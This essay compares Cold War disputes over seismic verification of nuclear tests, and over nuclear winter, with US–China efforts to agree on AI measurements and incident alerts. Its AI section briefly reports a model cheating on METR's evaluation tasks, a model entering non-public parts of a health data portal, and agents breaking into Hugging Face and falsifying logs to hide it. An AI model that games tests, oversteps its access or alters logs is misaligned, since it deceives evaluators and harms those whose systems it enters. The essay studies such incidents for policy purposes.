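An underground explosion compresses the rock around it, and the compression spreads through the Earth much as sound spreads through air. Seismologists call this the P wave, for "primary", because it reaches their instruments first. They can work out where it started by comparing its arrival times at several stations.

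Seismologists then have to rule out an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them. Explosions also produce relatively more high-frequency vibration than earthquakes.

Estimating the yield, or energy released, takes two more steps. Seismologists convert the size of the P wave into a magnitude, on a scale where each whole unit is a tenfold increase, and average the results from many stations. They then convert the magnitude into kilotons with a formula derived from earlier explosions of known yield.

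The right formula depends on the rock. The upper mantle beneath the American test site in Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the P wave, while the rock beneath the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk lets more of it through. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a published formula for each site, where Y is the yield in kilotons:

- Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y
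- Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The logarithm of 150 is about 2.176, so a Soviet test exactly at the limit would have a magnitude of 4.45 + (0.75 × 2.176), or about 6.08. An American analyst who used the Nevada formula to convert this magnitude back into a yield would subtract 3.92 and divide by 0.81, which gives about 2.67, the logarithm of 467. The legal test would therefore appear to have a yield of 467 kilotons, about three times the limit. Even a 44-kiloton Soviet test would appear to reach the limit.

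American seismologists had seen the same error in one of their own tests. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993).

Seismologists in both countries already knew that they had to correct for the rock, so they did not need a new theory. Moscow could have helped settle the size of the correction by disclosing the yields of a few past tests. The 1974 treaty provided for such an exchange, but only once it was ratified. The two governments did not exchange the data until June 1988, and the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990.

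### The experts in Geneva

The two governments had been arguing about seismic evidence since the 1950s. Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats discussed a test ban. Khrushchev objected that experts could not solve political problems, but he gave way, and official delegations met at the Conference of Experts in Geneva from 1 July 1958.

The delegates had only one underground nuclear test to study, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada called Rainier. Richards and Zavales (1996) recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected the explosion no more than 400 kilometres away. After scientists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording in Alaska. But that recording contained many signals of similar size within 24 hours, so an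 analyst who did not already know about Rainier could hardly have picked out its signal.

The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of explosions of one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations worldwide. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts and ten ships, which he thought could identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on his proposal. The delegates expected inconclusive readings between 20 times a year (the Soviet estimate) and 100 times (the American one), but the conference did not settle who could order an inspection in those cases.

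In January 1959, American negotiators presented recordings from new underground tests, which suggested that small explosions were much harder to identify than the experts had thought. When Soviet and American scientists met again that November, they disagreed about which seismograph to trust, which readings to discard and how to calculate magnitude. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth found in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the scientists divided by nationality on all these questions.

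They also derived different formulas from the same tests. The Americans proposed a magnitude of 3.65 + log₁₀ Y and the Soviet scientists 4.2 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y. For a one-kiloton explosion the results differ by about half a unit, which matters because small earthquakes are far more common than larger ones. The Americans calculated that a network looking for one-kiloton tests would have to distinguish them from 25,000 earthquakes a year, while the final Soviet figure was 3,000. The later Nevada formula gives 3.92 for one kiloton, almost exactly halfway between the two results, but it applies to explosions below the water table and may not suit the tests of 1958.

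The most heated argument was about concealment. Physicists at RAND had calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton test might look like a one-kiloton test. Soviet seismologists replied that a cavity would make essentially no difference, or might even strengthen the signal. Albert Latter, who had helped develop the theory, opposed a test ban, and the chief Soviet delegate, Yevgeny Fedorov, asked whether Latter had come to help end testing or to prevent that.

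National loyalty and policy preferences do not fully explain the scientists' positions. The American physicist Hans Bethe strongly favoured arms control, but he joined Latter in defending the cavity theory, which weakened the case for a treaty. Later experiments showed that he was right about the principle. An American explosion in a salt cavity in 1966 produced a signal about 60 times weaker than normal, and a Soviet one in 1976 produced a signal about 30 times weaker, according to Amramina and Pilipenko's Russian-language history, *The Soviet–American Project for Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests* (2018). These reductions were large, but much smaller than RAND had predicted.

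Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that the Americans had orders to disagree. Under Haas's theory, experts who judge evidence by the same standards should reach the same conclusions. But in 1959 the two delegations had so few explosions to study that each could defend the interpretation that suited its government.

More data might have helped, but only if the other side believed them. In 1960 the Soviet delegation reported that 660 tons of chemical explosive, fired underground in Central Asia, had produced as strong a signal as a five-kiloton test like Rainier would. Latter refused to accept this without details. Khalturin and colleagues find the report understandable now that seismologists know how much the rock in Nevada differs from the rock in Soviet territory. The report the Americans dismissed was an early clue to the correction they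 would argue about in the 1980s.

### Accusations of cheating

When the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force unit that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above it. In 1977 the unit's scientific advisers accepted that it had to correct its estimates for the rock at the test site. But they recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because they wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. The American formula was secret, but published formulas suggest that with half the correction, a legal 150-kiloton test near Semipalatinsk would still have looked like one of about 265 kilotons.

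From 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit. Van der Vink and Paine attribute these accusations to the low correction. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but random error would explain the excess.

Officials also misrepresented the margin of error. Seismologists described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below. It had the same chance of being measured above 600, and a government planning to cheat could not know whether the estimate would be too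 low or too high.

Stations on Soviet territory could have reduced the margin of error, because they would also have picked up waves that are weak or absent farther away. Combining three independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, gives an estimate accurate to within a factor of about 1.5.

Soviet secrecy made the dispute harder to resolve. Amramina and Pilipenko recall that before Western journals reached Soviet libraries, censors cut out articles on the alleged violations, including those arguing that no violation had occurred.

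### Stations around the test sites

Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but Reagan declined. Two months later, at a conference in Copenhagen, Evgeny Velikhov proposed that scientists set up a private network to detect explosions, and said they needed nobody's permission. Frank von Hippel offered to look for Western partners. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), was working on a similar plan, which he presented at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986.

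Velikhov needed permission and got it over a weekend, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). On 28 May he and Adrian DeWind, chairman of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), signed an agreement to place three stations around each country's main test site. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes the project's purpose as demonstrating that verification was no obstacle to a ban, so the project was advocacy as well as research.

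An American team set up the first station on 9 July. The three Kazakh stations, at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, formed a triangle 200 to 300 kilometres from the test site. In 1987 the scientists moved the seismometers into boreholes about 100 metres deep, away from noise at the surface.

At first the instruments had no nuclear tests to record because of the Soviet moratorium, but they picked up background vibration and mine blasts. Moscow had not decided whether to let the Americans record any later tests, and Cochran told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the Soviets might not want those tests measured precisely. The Soviets resumed testing in February 1987, and that June the partners agreed to move the stations.

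In September 1987 the scientists set off three chemical explosions, two of about 9 tons and one of 20 tons. The stations recorded all three, although the 20-ton charge, at the test site, produced the weakest signal because it blew out of the ground. Seismologists concluded that such a network could detect explosions as small as 0.01 kilotons, and Soviet researchers developed a method for locating them to within 3 to 5 kilometres. They also found that an explosion near Semipalatinsk should produce waves more than twice as large as those from an equal explosion in Nevada.

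Distant seismometers were already very sensitive. Ringdal (1990) estimated that a group of them in Norway could detect explosions of 0.1 kilotons at Semipalatinsk. But identifying an event could take much longer than detecting it. A tremor near the Soviet Arctic test site on 1 August 1986, during the moratorium, aroused suspicion. Peter Smith, an earth scientist at Britain's Open University, reported that an analysis published in 1989 finally showed it was an earthquake.

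Some officials in both governments opposed the project's aims. The Soviet defence ministry and the ministry responsible for nuclear weapons opposed monitoring agreements with the United States. In Washington, DeWind's connections helped speed up permits for the equipment, but in November 1986 the State Department refused to let a Soviet team enter Nevada. The team had to choose the sites for its stations from documents, and those stations began work only in early 1988.

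In 1987, members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 more seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea, even as the administration complained that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

The project had more effect on the House of Representatives, which voted in August 1986 to suspend American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel and colleagues credit the Soviet display of openness for the vote. It took six more years to win enough votes in the Senate to stop American testing.

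Velikhov answered another American accusation with the same openness. In 1987 he took visiting congressmen to a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and they saw that its design suited early warning better than directing missile interceptors. Its location still violated the ABM Treaty, as the Soviet foreign minister admitted two years later.

### The Black Sea experiment

Cochran and Velikhov next tried to detect a warhead. The Soviets wanted arms control to cover American sea-launched cruise missiles, which could reach Moscow from the waters around Europe. American negotiators replied that nobody could tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one without intrusive inspection.

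With Gorbachev's support, Velikhov borrowed the cruiser *Slava* for one day, 5 July 1989, with a nuclear-armed cruise missile in one of its launchers. Plutonium gives off neutrons, and a Soviet detector on a helicopter picked them up from up to 70 metres. On board, American and Soviet physicists used separate instruments to measure the warhead's gamma rays.

The experiment showed that a detector could find a warhead by its radiation without anyone opening the missile, at least on a ship with a cooperative crew, but the detector had to be very close. Soviet physicists later disclosed that they had already flown the helicopter system over American nuclear-armed ships.

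A joint group that von Hippel and the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev set up in 1987 also studied how to verify the destruction of warheads, which the INF Treaty did not require. The group published a method in 1990. The US Department of Energy did not refute it, but questioned the value of counting destroyed warheads when nobody knew how many the Soviet Union had.

### The official experiment and the inspectors

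In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet and American officials each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Reagan administration wanted to use a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the spreading shock wave crushes the cable. How fast the cable shortens indicates the yield.

CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test, because the host country has to help install the cable beforehand. It was therefore useful for checking compliance with the 150-kiloton limit but not with a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some people in the government saw this limitation as an advantage because they hoped to slow progress towards a ban.

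At the Nevada explosion, CORRTEX gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, apparently above the legal limit, while Soviet seismologists measured 140 kilotons from a distance. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the American method had detected an American violation. But CORRTEX had a stated margin of error of 30 per cent, so all these readings were compatible with a legal test. Van der Vink and Paine quote a finding from *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that well-calibrated seismic measurements could be about as accurate as CORRTEX. Paine worked for the NRDC and van der Vink for a university seismology consortium, but the finding came from the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency of Congress.

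In June 1990 the governments signed a new protocol to the 1974 treaty. It allowed inspections at the site of an explosion and the use of three seismic stations in the testing country.

The NRDC project came before all of this, but it is hard to show that it was the cause. Amramina and Pilipenko, who worked at the institute that carried out the Soviet half of the project, draw on Barth and Matthew Evangelista to describe its political effects. In *Catalysts of Change* (2006), Barth treated the project as Gorbachev's chance to convince Washington that he was serious about arms control. Evangelista described Reagan as acknowledging this at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 while refusing to stop testing. If so, Gorbachev had gained some credibility without changing American policy.

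The Soviet Union had also shown some willingness to admit foreign instruments long before 1986. Khrushchev offered in 1962 to accept a few black boxes. During test ban talks in 1979, the United States proposed an American seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviet Union agreed a few months later. By then Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, and Washington had decided it could not supply the equipment.

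Other factors also mattered. The Chernobyl disaster happened in 1986, a month before the NRDC agreement, and Amramina and Pilipenko think it made Gorbachev's wish to end testing more convincing to people who had doubted him. Diplomacy probably mattered more to the official experiment. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that, after the moratorium failed to win over Washington, Moscow had mainly wanted to avoid offending Reagan and Bush. It hoped for agreements on strategic missiles and conventional forces in Europe. This would explain why Soviet negotiators accepted CORRTEX, which the NRDC scientists had not proposed and most seismologists considered inferior.

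Seismologists who had taken part in the project told Amramina and Pilipenko that specialists already knew most of its scientific results, including the difference between the rocks. But the project brought those results to politicians' attention and made it much harder to defend the claim that nobody could monitor Soviet tests from Soviet soil.

The NRDC project's clearest practical legacy was more seismic stations. After the Soviet Union let the NRDC in, the American university consortium IRIS negotiated its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and a joint programme began in April 1988 with the US Geological Survey as a partner. By 1993 the programme had 11 stations working across the former Soviet Union, and a similar number in the United States were sending data to Russia.

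## Whether AI offers scientists common measurements

The seismologists who argued about Soviet nuclear tests disagreed about rocks, instruments and formulas, but they were all trying to estimate the same physical quantity, the energy an explosion released, which a treaty can limit in kilotons. AI has no agreed equivalent, but American and Chinese scientists could choose to measure the computing that goes into a model, its performance on tests, or the accidents it causes.

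### Counting computation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations computers perform to train a model. For most language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector could check that figure against the hardware. If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, ran at 40 per cent of capacity for 90 days, they would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer that declared this total while running 50,000 such chips would have to explain how it used the remaining capacity.

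Governments could write a compute limit into an agreement, much as the United States and the Soviet Union wrote a 150-kiloton limit into the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If efficiency triples every year, a fixed cap will after two years allow performance that originally required nine times as much computation, and after four years 81 times as much. To keep the cap equally strict, governments would have to cut it by two-thirds every year. Nobody had to revise the kiloton limit like this, because a 150-kiloton explosion released as much energy in 1990 as in 1974.

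The governments would also have to agree on how fast training efficiency improves. Over two years, it would rise fourfold if it doubled annually, but 25-fold if it grew fivefold annually. Researchers estimate the rate by comparing how much computation older and newer models need to reach the same score, so the governments could not keep a compute limit up to date without also agreeing on tests of capability. Training compute also does not capture gains made after training, such as those from letting a finished model work longer on each problem.

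### Testing what models can do

METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, produces one of the best-known measures of capability. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and estimates the length of task that the model would complete in half of its attempts, which it calls the model's time horizon.

In June 2026 METR (2026) published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had tried to cheat on some tasks. METR's standard method counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. This interval was so wide because no data remained for several of the most informative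 long tasks. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

METR's highest estimate is about 24 times its lowest, while the Nevada formula overstated Soviet yields about threefold. Moscow could have helped settle the dispute over yields by disclosing a few figures, but disclosure would not settle the differences between METR's estimates, because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as success. An employer who wants a job done properly should treat cheating as failure. A government that fears a model might break out of a secure computer system has reason to count some of the same behaviour as a worrying success.

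The two countries could agree on a convention or report all three numbers. This would help with the scoring, but 270 hours would still be far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Evaluators have to keep writing longer and harder tasks, and the results from each new set may not be comparable with the old ones.

Scientists in the two countries also need to check each other's results. The seismologists of the 1980s eventually had stations in both countries, but at present checking AI results is much easier for Americans than for the Chinese. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation which found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests to make bioweapons less reliably than American models did. American researchers can download almost all Chinese models and run such tests because the models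 are open source, but Chinese researchers cannot do the same with the most capable American models. In a later article for Brookings, MacCarthy and Schonander note that the American company Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to its model Claude Mythos, and that in July 2026 the US government still restricted the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

### Deciding what counts as an incident

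Even for accidents, where something has visibly gone wrong, the planned US–China incident channel still has no public threshold for an alert. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two governments lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

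An incident in Australia shows why the criteria for alerts matter. OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a health data portal, during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The incident would call for an alert under Paul Triolo's test of unauthorised access. Kyle Chan told VOA that he expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The incident would not meet that standard. Both standards are sensible, but Triolo's would produce many more alerts.

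The tremor from a nuclear test crosses borders without the host government's consent, but news of an AI accident inside a company's computers may not get out unless the company reports it. Even the company's records may be misleading. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs. The black boxes that Khrushchev and Kennedy discussed had seals to prevent tampering, and a reliable reporting system for AI would need logs that the agents could not alter.

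### Where scientists agree and where they divide

Scientists have reached some agreement without a common unit of measurement. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, continued the work of an interim report to which Chinese scientists had contributed. The 2026 report records agreement that general-purpose models are improving quickly but unevenly, and that tests before release are a poor guide to how a model will behave afterwards. The report has some standing outside the West, since an essay from a Chinese state security think tank, one of several that aisafetychina collected in May, cites it.

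The Singapore Consensus of 2025 came out of a conference that included American and Chinese researchers. The participants agreed on a three-part research agenda: assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems already in use. Agreeing on which questions to study falls short of what Haas required of an epistemic community.

Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is and when it might happen. The International AI Safety Report describes this disagreement without resolving it. Some experts consider the scenario implausible, while others think it likely enough, or bad enough, to demand action now. The report came out before the break-in at Hugging Face, which may have changed some minds, although a group of agents that escapes a test is still far from being a system that nobody can stop.

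The dispute does not divide neatly by country. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told People's Daily (2026) that the main current method of teaching models human values, which relies on people's feedback, would very probably fail with superintelligence. He preferred to go somewhat slower and ensure safety. In November an article in the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an AI whose goals departed from human expectations could threaten human survival, according to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. Some readers may take the article as the journal's own view, but it did not call for a slowdown. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely. The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet AI far beyond it. If so, their scientists could agree with Western colleagues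 about every current test result and still disagree about the danger.

### Liu Chong's shared vocabulary

At the end of September 2026, Liu Chong proposed that the United States and China begin with terminology, according to a Korean-language report by Choi Heon-kyu of Newspim (2026) that drew on the *South China Morning Post*. Liu directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. He argued that AI changes too fast for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous systems. He wanted a common understanding of the risks and a system for adjusting the response as they change, rather than abstract red lines. He also wanted the arrangement to be modest enough to last even if competition got worse.

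He said the countries need terms that governments, companies and researchers all understand. These would establish how much independent action by an AI system amounts to dangerous autonomy, which behaviour is a security incident, and at what point a developer should slow or stop training. He said the countries need not share model parameters or core technology, or adopt the same industrial policy.

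A shared answer to the last question would itself be a red line, though the parties would expect it to change. Liu's proposal therefore only postpones the hardest negotiation. This may be wise, since diplomats cannot usefully negotiate a limit on "dangerous autonomy" until they agree on what it means. His other demands are less neutral. He wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks because many of their best models are closed. That would correct an imbalance in what outsiders can check, but it would also give a Chinese intelligence ministry a good deal of information about its rivals.

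Liu's view is not settled policy even within his institute. After the September summit, Li Yan, who heads the institute's research on technology and cybersecurity, wrote for the Hong Kong outlet HK01 that the two countries could set up an incident-reporting system and draw red lines around high-risk behaviour. The scientists at the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Beijing had also chosen red lines, as Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* reported.

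Work on a common vocabulary had begun years earlier. The Chinese edition of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, counts 14 meetings since October 2019. Each side has published three reports on AI terms. Yet the governments still cannot agree whether to call their own dialogue "AI" or "super intelligence", so officials do not automatically adopt a glossary written by experts.

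### Whether joint research could narrow the dispute

Defenders of the Cold War model can reply that nuclear science was also unsettled when the talks began. In 1959, seismologists divided by nationality. By the end of the 1980s, their successors were running stations together, and the dispute over Soviet test yields had become a manageable question about margins of error. Defenders can therefore argue that scientists come to agree on measurements by working together, and should not wait for agreement before starting.

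The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks that talks are premature, but it is less reassuring about how long they might take. During the roughly 30 years that the narrowing took, the rock beneath Semipalatinsk stayed the same, so Soviet findings from 1960 were still relevant in the 1980s. Results about AI models go out of date much faster. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026 and released Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, on 9 June. METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol appeared later that month. A joint study that took two years to organise, carry out and publish would mostly describe models that developers had already replaced.

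AI researchers have one advantage over the seismologists, who had to wait for a nuclear explosion. They can run the same test on the same model hundreds of times in a week, and two teams with access to the model can repeat each other's work almost at once. A rule for scoring cheating, a standard log format or a requirement to publish confidence intervals would also apply to later models, though evaluators would have to check that it still worked.

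New recordings cast doubt on the Geneva experts' monitoring plan within months. Scientists who propose a numerical limit today, such as a compute cap or a maximum time horizon, should expect similar doubts. They would do better to agree on how to revise the limit, and who may call for a revision, than to stake their credibility on the first number.

### Technical topics that are safe to share

Joint research raises an older worry, that a rival will learn something useful for weapons. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) distinguish the danger that a meeting might spread knowledge of how to build more capable systems from the danger that it might reveal how capable a country's systems already are. A participant could disclose the latter to build trust, or a discussion of research priorities could give it away. A rival that learned of a weakness in the AI running critical infrastructure,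 for example, would know what to attack.

Safety research does not separate cleanly from research on capabilities. The use of human feedback to train models makes them safer, but it also makes them more useful, including to an army. Guest and Williams add that work on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, seems to have contributed to models that can handle longer texts. They therefore recommend technical subjects that should do little to improve performance:

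- ways to keep AI systems safe when they interact with each other;
- ways to stop systems from seeking excessive influence;
- ways to detect when a system is behaving abnormally.

Participants could also discuss rules for audits and testing before release, lessons from regulation, and how an accident might become a catastrophe. Guest and Williams suggest sharing technical details of tests for abilities that could help a misaligned system evade oversight. For other model evaluations, they propose discussing how to govern the testing. This caution makes sense because a detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may show readers which steps are difficult and how to get past them.

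MacCarthy and Schonander would go further and have government experts exchange testing protocols and methods of reducing risk for cyberattacks and for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent expected an exchange of "best practices" for testing advanced models, but it is unclear how much detail he had in mind. Officials could compare procedures, such as who runs the tests and what happens when a model fails, without revealing the most dangerous test questions.

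Guest and Williams leave out the risk that attending a meeting exposes participants to espionage, which a safe agenda does not reduce. They find the effect on the AI race unclear. One formal model they cite implies that more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, but in a later one, this is true only where a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of winning.

The scoring of METR's tests would be a good subject for an early meeting. American and Chinese evaluators could work through examples of an open model cheating on the tests and decide how to count them, without teaching anyone to build a stronger system. Neither side would have to reveal the scores of its own unreleased models.

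## Nuclear winter and the need for a shared image of catastrophe

In 1983 American and Soviet scientists publicly agreed that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could leave much of the Northern Hemisphere, including the country that fired first, dark and frozen. Mikhail Gorbachev later said the warning had moved him to act. If it did, American and Chinese leaders might need an equally vivid picture of what AI could do to both their countries before they accept any limits on it.

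### How smoke would cool the ground

Sunlight normally passes through the air and warms the ground. Soot, the black part of smoke, absorbs sunlight before it reaches the ground, so the surrounding air heats up while the ground cools. The heated air rises and carries the soot above the rain that would otherwise wash it out.

The chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the danger in 1982 in the Swedish journal *Ambio*. According to Goure (1986), in *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986*, a report for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, they estimated that smoke from burning forests and cities could absorb 50 to 99 per cent of sunlight. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, explained that nuclear tests had never had this effect because they had taken place one at a time over many years, mostly above deserts, tundra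 and coral atolls, where there was little to burn.

Carl Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell University, had worked out the consequences with Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack. They simulated several dozen possible wars and published the results in *Science* in December 1983 as *Nuclear winter*. Sagan described five of the wars in detail:

| Targets | Total yield (megatons) | Explosions | What rises into the air |
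|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and military sites (baseline) | 5,000 | 10,400 | Smoke from cities and suburbs, and dust |
| Military sites | 3,000 | 2,250 | Dust only |
| Cities | 100 | 1,000 | Smoke from inner cities |
| Military sites, severe assumptions | 5,000 | 700 | Dust only, but six times as much per megaton |
| Cities and military sites, severe assumptions | 10,000 | 16,160 | Smoke from inner cities, and dust at the severe rate |

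The smoke estimates multiply the area burned by the fuel on each square metre and the share of that fuel that becomes smoke. In the baseline war, 12,000 square kilometres of inner city burn, with 100 kilograms of fuel per square metre. That makes 1.2 billion tonnes of fuel, of which 1.1 per cent, or about 13 million tonnes, becomes smoke. In the suburbs, 230,000 square kilometres burn, with 15 kilograms of fuel per square metre. That makes about 3.5 billion tonnes of fuel, of which 3.6 per cent, or roughly 124 million tonnes, becomes smoke. The total is about 137 million tonnes, which is above the level of around 100 million at which Sagan expected severe cooling to begin.

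In many of the simulated wars of several thousand megatons, daylight fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25 °C. Even the mildest of Sagan's five cases temporarily cooled the land by about 10 °C, and he reported that a drop of 12 to 15 °C would wipe out American wheat and corn. The most surprising result came from a war against cities alone, which used only 0.8 per cent of the world's strategic arsenals. Sagan put the threshold for severe effects at a few hundred explosions over cities, or 2,000 to 3,000 large explosions at ground level. He concluded that the two governments should cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their existing size, so that no war could cross that threshold.

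The model was crude because it tracked smoke and dust up and down through a column of air but not sideways with the wind. Sagan thought winds might reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent, for example from 40 °C to 30 °C, but he left this correction out as a margin of safety. He also left out effects that would have made the cold last longer.

### The Moscow model and the satellite link

Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran the best-known Soviet simulation at the Academy of Sciences' Computing Centre, where the mathematician Nikita Moiseev had set up a group to model the global climate. They adapted a 1971 American model that divided the lower atmosphere into two layers and the globe into blocks of 12 degrees by 15. Although their computer had less memory than an IBM personal computer, they produced the first three-dimensional simulation of a nuclear winter. Their simulation let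 ocean temperatures change, whereas the first American simulations held them fixed.

Aleksandrov and Stenchikov also made a large mistake. They took the American figure for all the light that smoke and dust would absorb or scatter, and treated it as absorption alone. This made their absorption optical depth, a measure of how strongly a layer of smoke dims light by absorbing it, about three times too large. Stenchikov and an East German colleague reduced it from 7 to 2.2 in 1985. With the sun overhead, less than 0.1 per cent of the light escapes absorption at 7, and about 11 per cent does at 2.2. An American climate scientist calculated that the error was equivalent to putting about 1,000 million tonnes of smoke into the air instead of the 225 million that Turco's group had assumed.

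Soviet spokesmen nevertheless announced that they had independently confirmed the American findings, and Sagan publicly thanked his Soviet colleagues for "independent confirmations". But the Moscow scientists had used Western figures for the size of the war and the amount of smoke, and usually chose the most severe ones. Two models that start from the same guess about smoke can agree closely even if the guess is wrong. The agreement between the Soviet and American models was still useful evidence that that much smoke would cool the land, whichever model one used.

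A second Soviet group, under Georgy Golitsyn, had studied dust storms on Mars and adapted that work to the Earth. Ginzburg, a member of the group, describes in *The "nuclear winter" theory development in the works of G.S. Golitsyn* how they looked for natural analogues of the predicted cooling. The group brought its own expertise, but it too took its war scenarios and smoke figures from the West.

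The scientists presented their findings to the public in Washington on 31 October and 1 November 1983, and selected participants spoke to colleagues in Moscow by satellite television. Sagan asked the Soviet scientists for the size of the particles that Soviet nuclear tests had thrown up before 1963, measurements of smoke from large fires in the Soviet Union, and the nuclear war scenarios they considered likely. The Soviet scientists never sent any of this information. Further meetings in Tallinn and Leningrad the following spring produced nothing new, and in September 1984 Turco complained that he had seen "little evidence of objective scientific analyses" from the Soviet side.

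Goure offered a partial excuse in an earlier report. The Soviet government kept its war plans secret, so its scientists could not use them in public work. That secrecy does not explain why the scientists kept quiet about forest fires.

American sceptics complained about the Washington meeting too. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) pointed out that the publicity came weeks before the article in *Science*. Sagan had also written for *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, before other scientists could read the full paper. But the group had not avoided scrutiny, since almost 100 scientists had discussed the findings at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April.

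### Milder estimates

Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research ran a three-dimensional model with winds, oceans and rain. They argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986 that the weather after a nuclear war would be more like autumn than deep winter, and that the climate effects were very unlikely to threaten human survival. They still thought that failed harvests might kill huge numbers of people, including in countries far from the war.

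In January 1990 Turco, Toon and their three original co-authors revised their figures. *Climate and Smoke* estimated that a full-scale war in summer would cool northern mid-latitude land by an average of 10 to 20 °C, and by up to 35 °C in places. Cities contained only a third to a half as much of some fuels, such as construction timber, as first estimated. But burning fuel produced about five or six times as much soot as the team had assumed, and rain would initially remove less of it. The paper also identified new dangers, including damage to the ozone layer and the failure of monsoon rains.

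The five said these corrections had largely cancelled out and the predictions had changed little. This is fair if we compare averages, since they gave the original estimate as an average cooling of 10 to 25 °C. But the public had mostly heard about the much lower temperatures predicted for the interiors of the continents. The five were also reviewing their own theory, although studies by the US National Academy of Sciences and several international bodies supported its basic physics.

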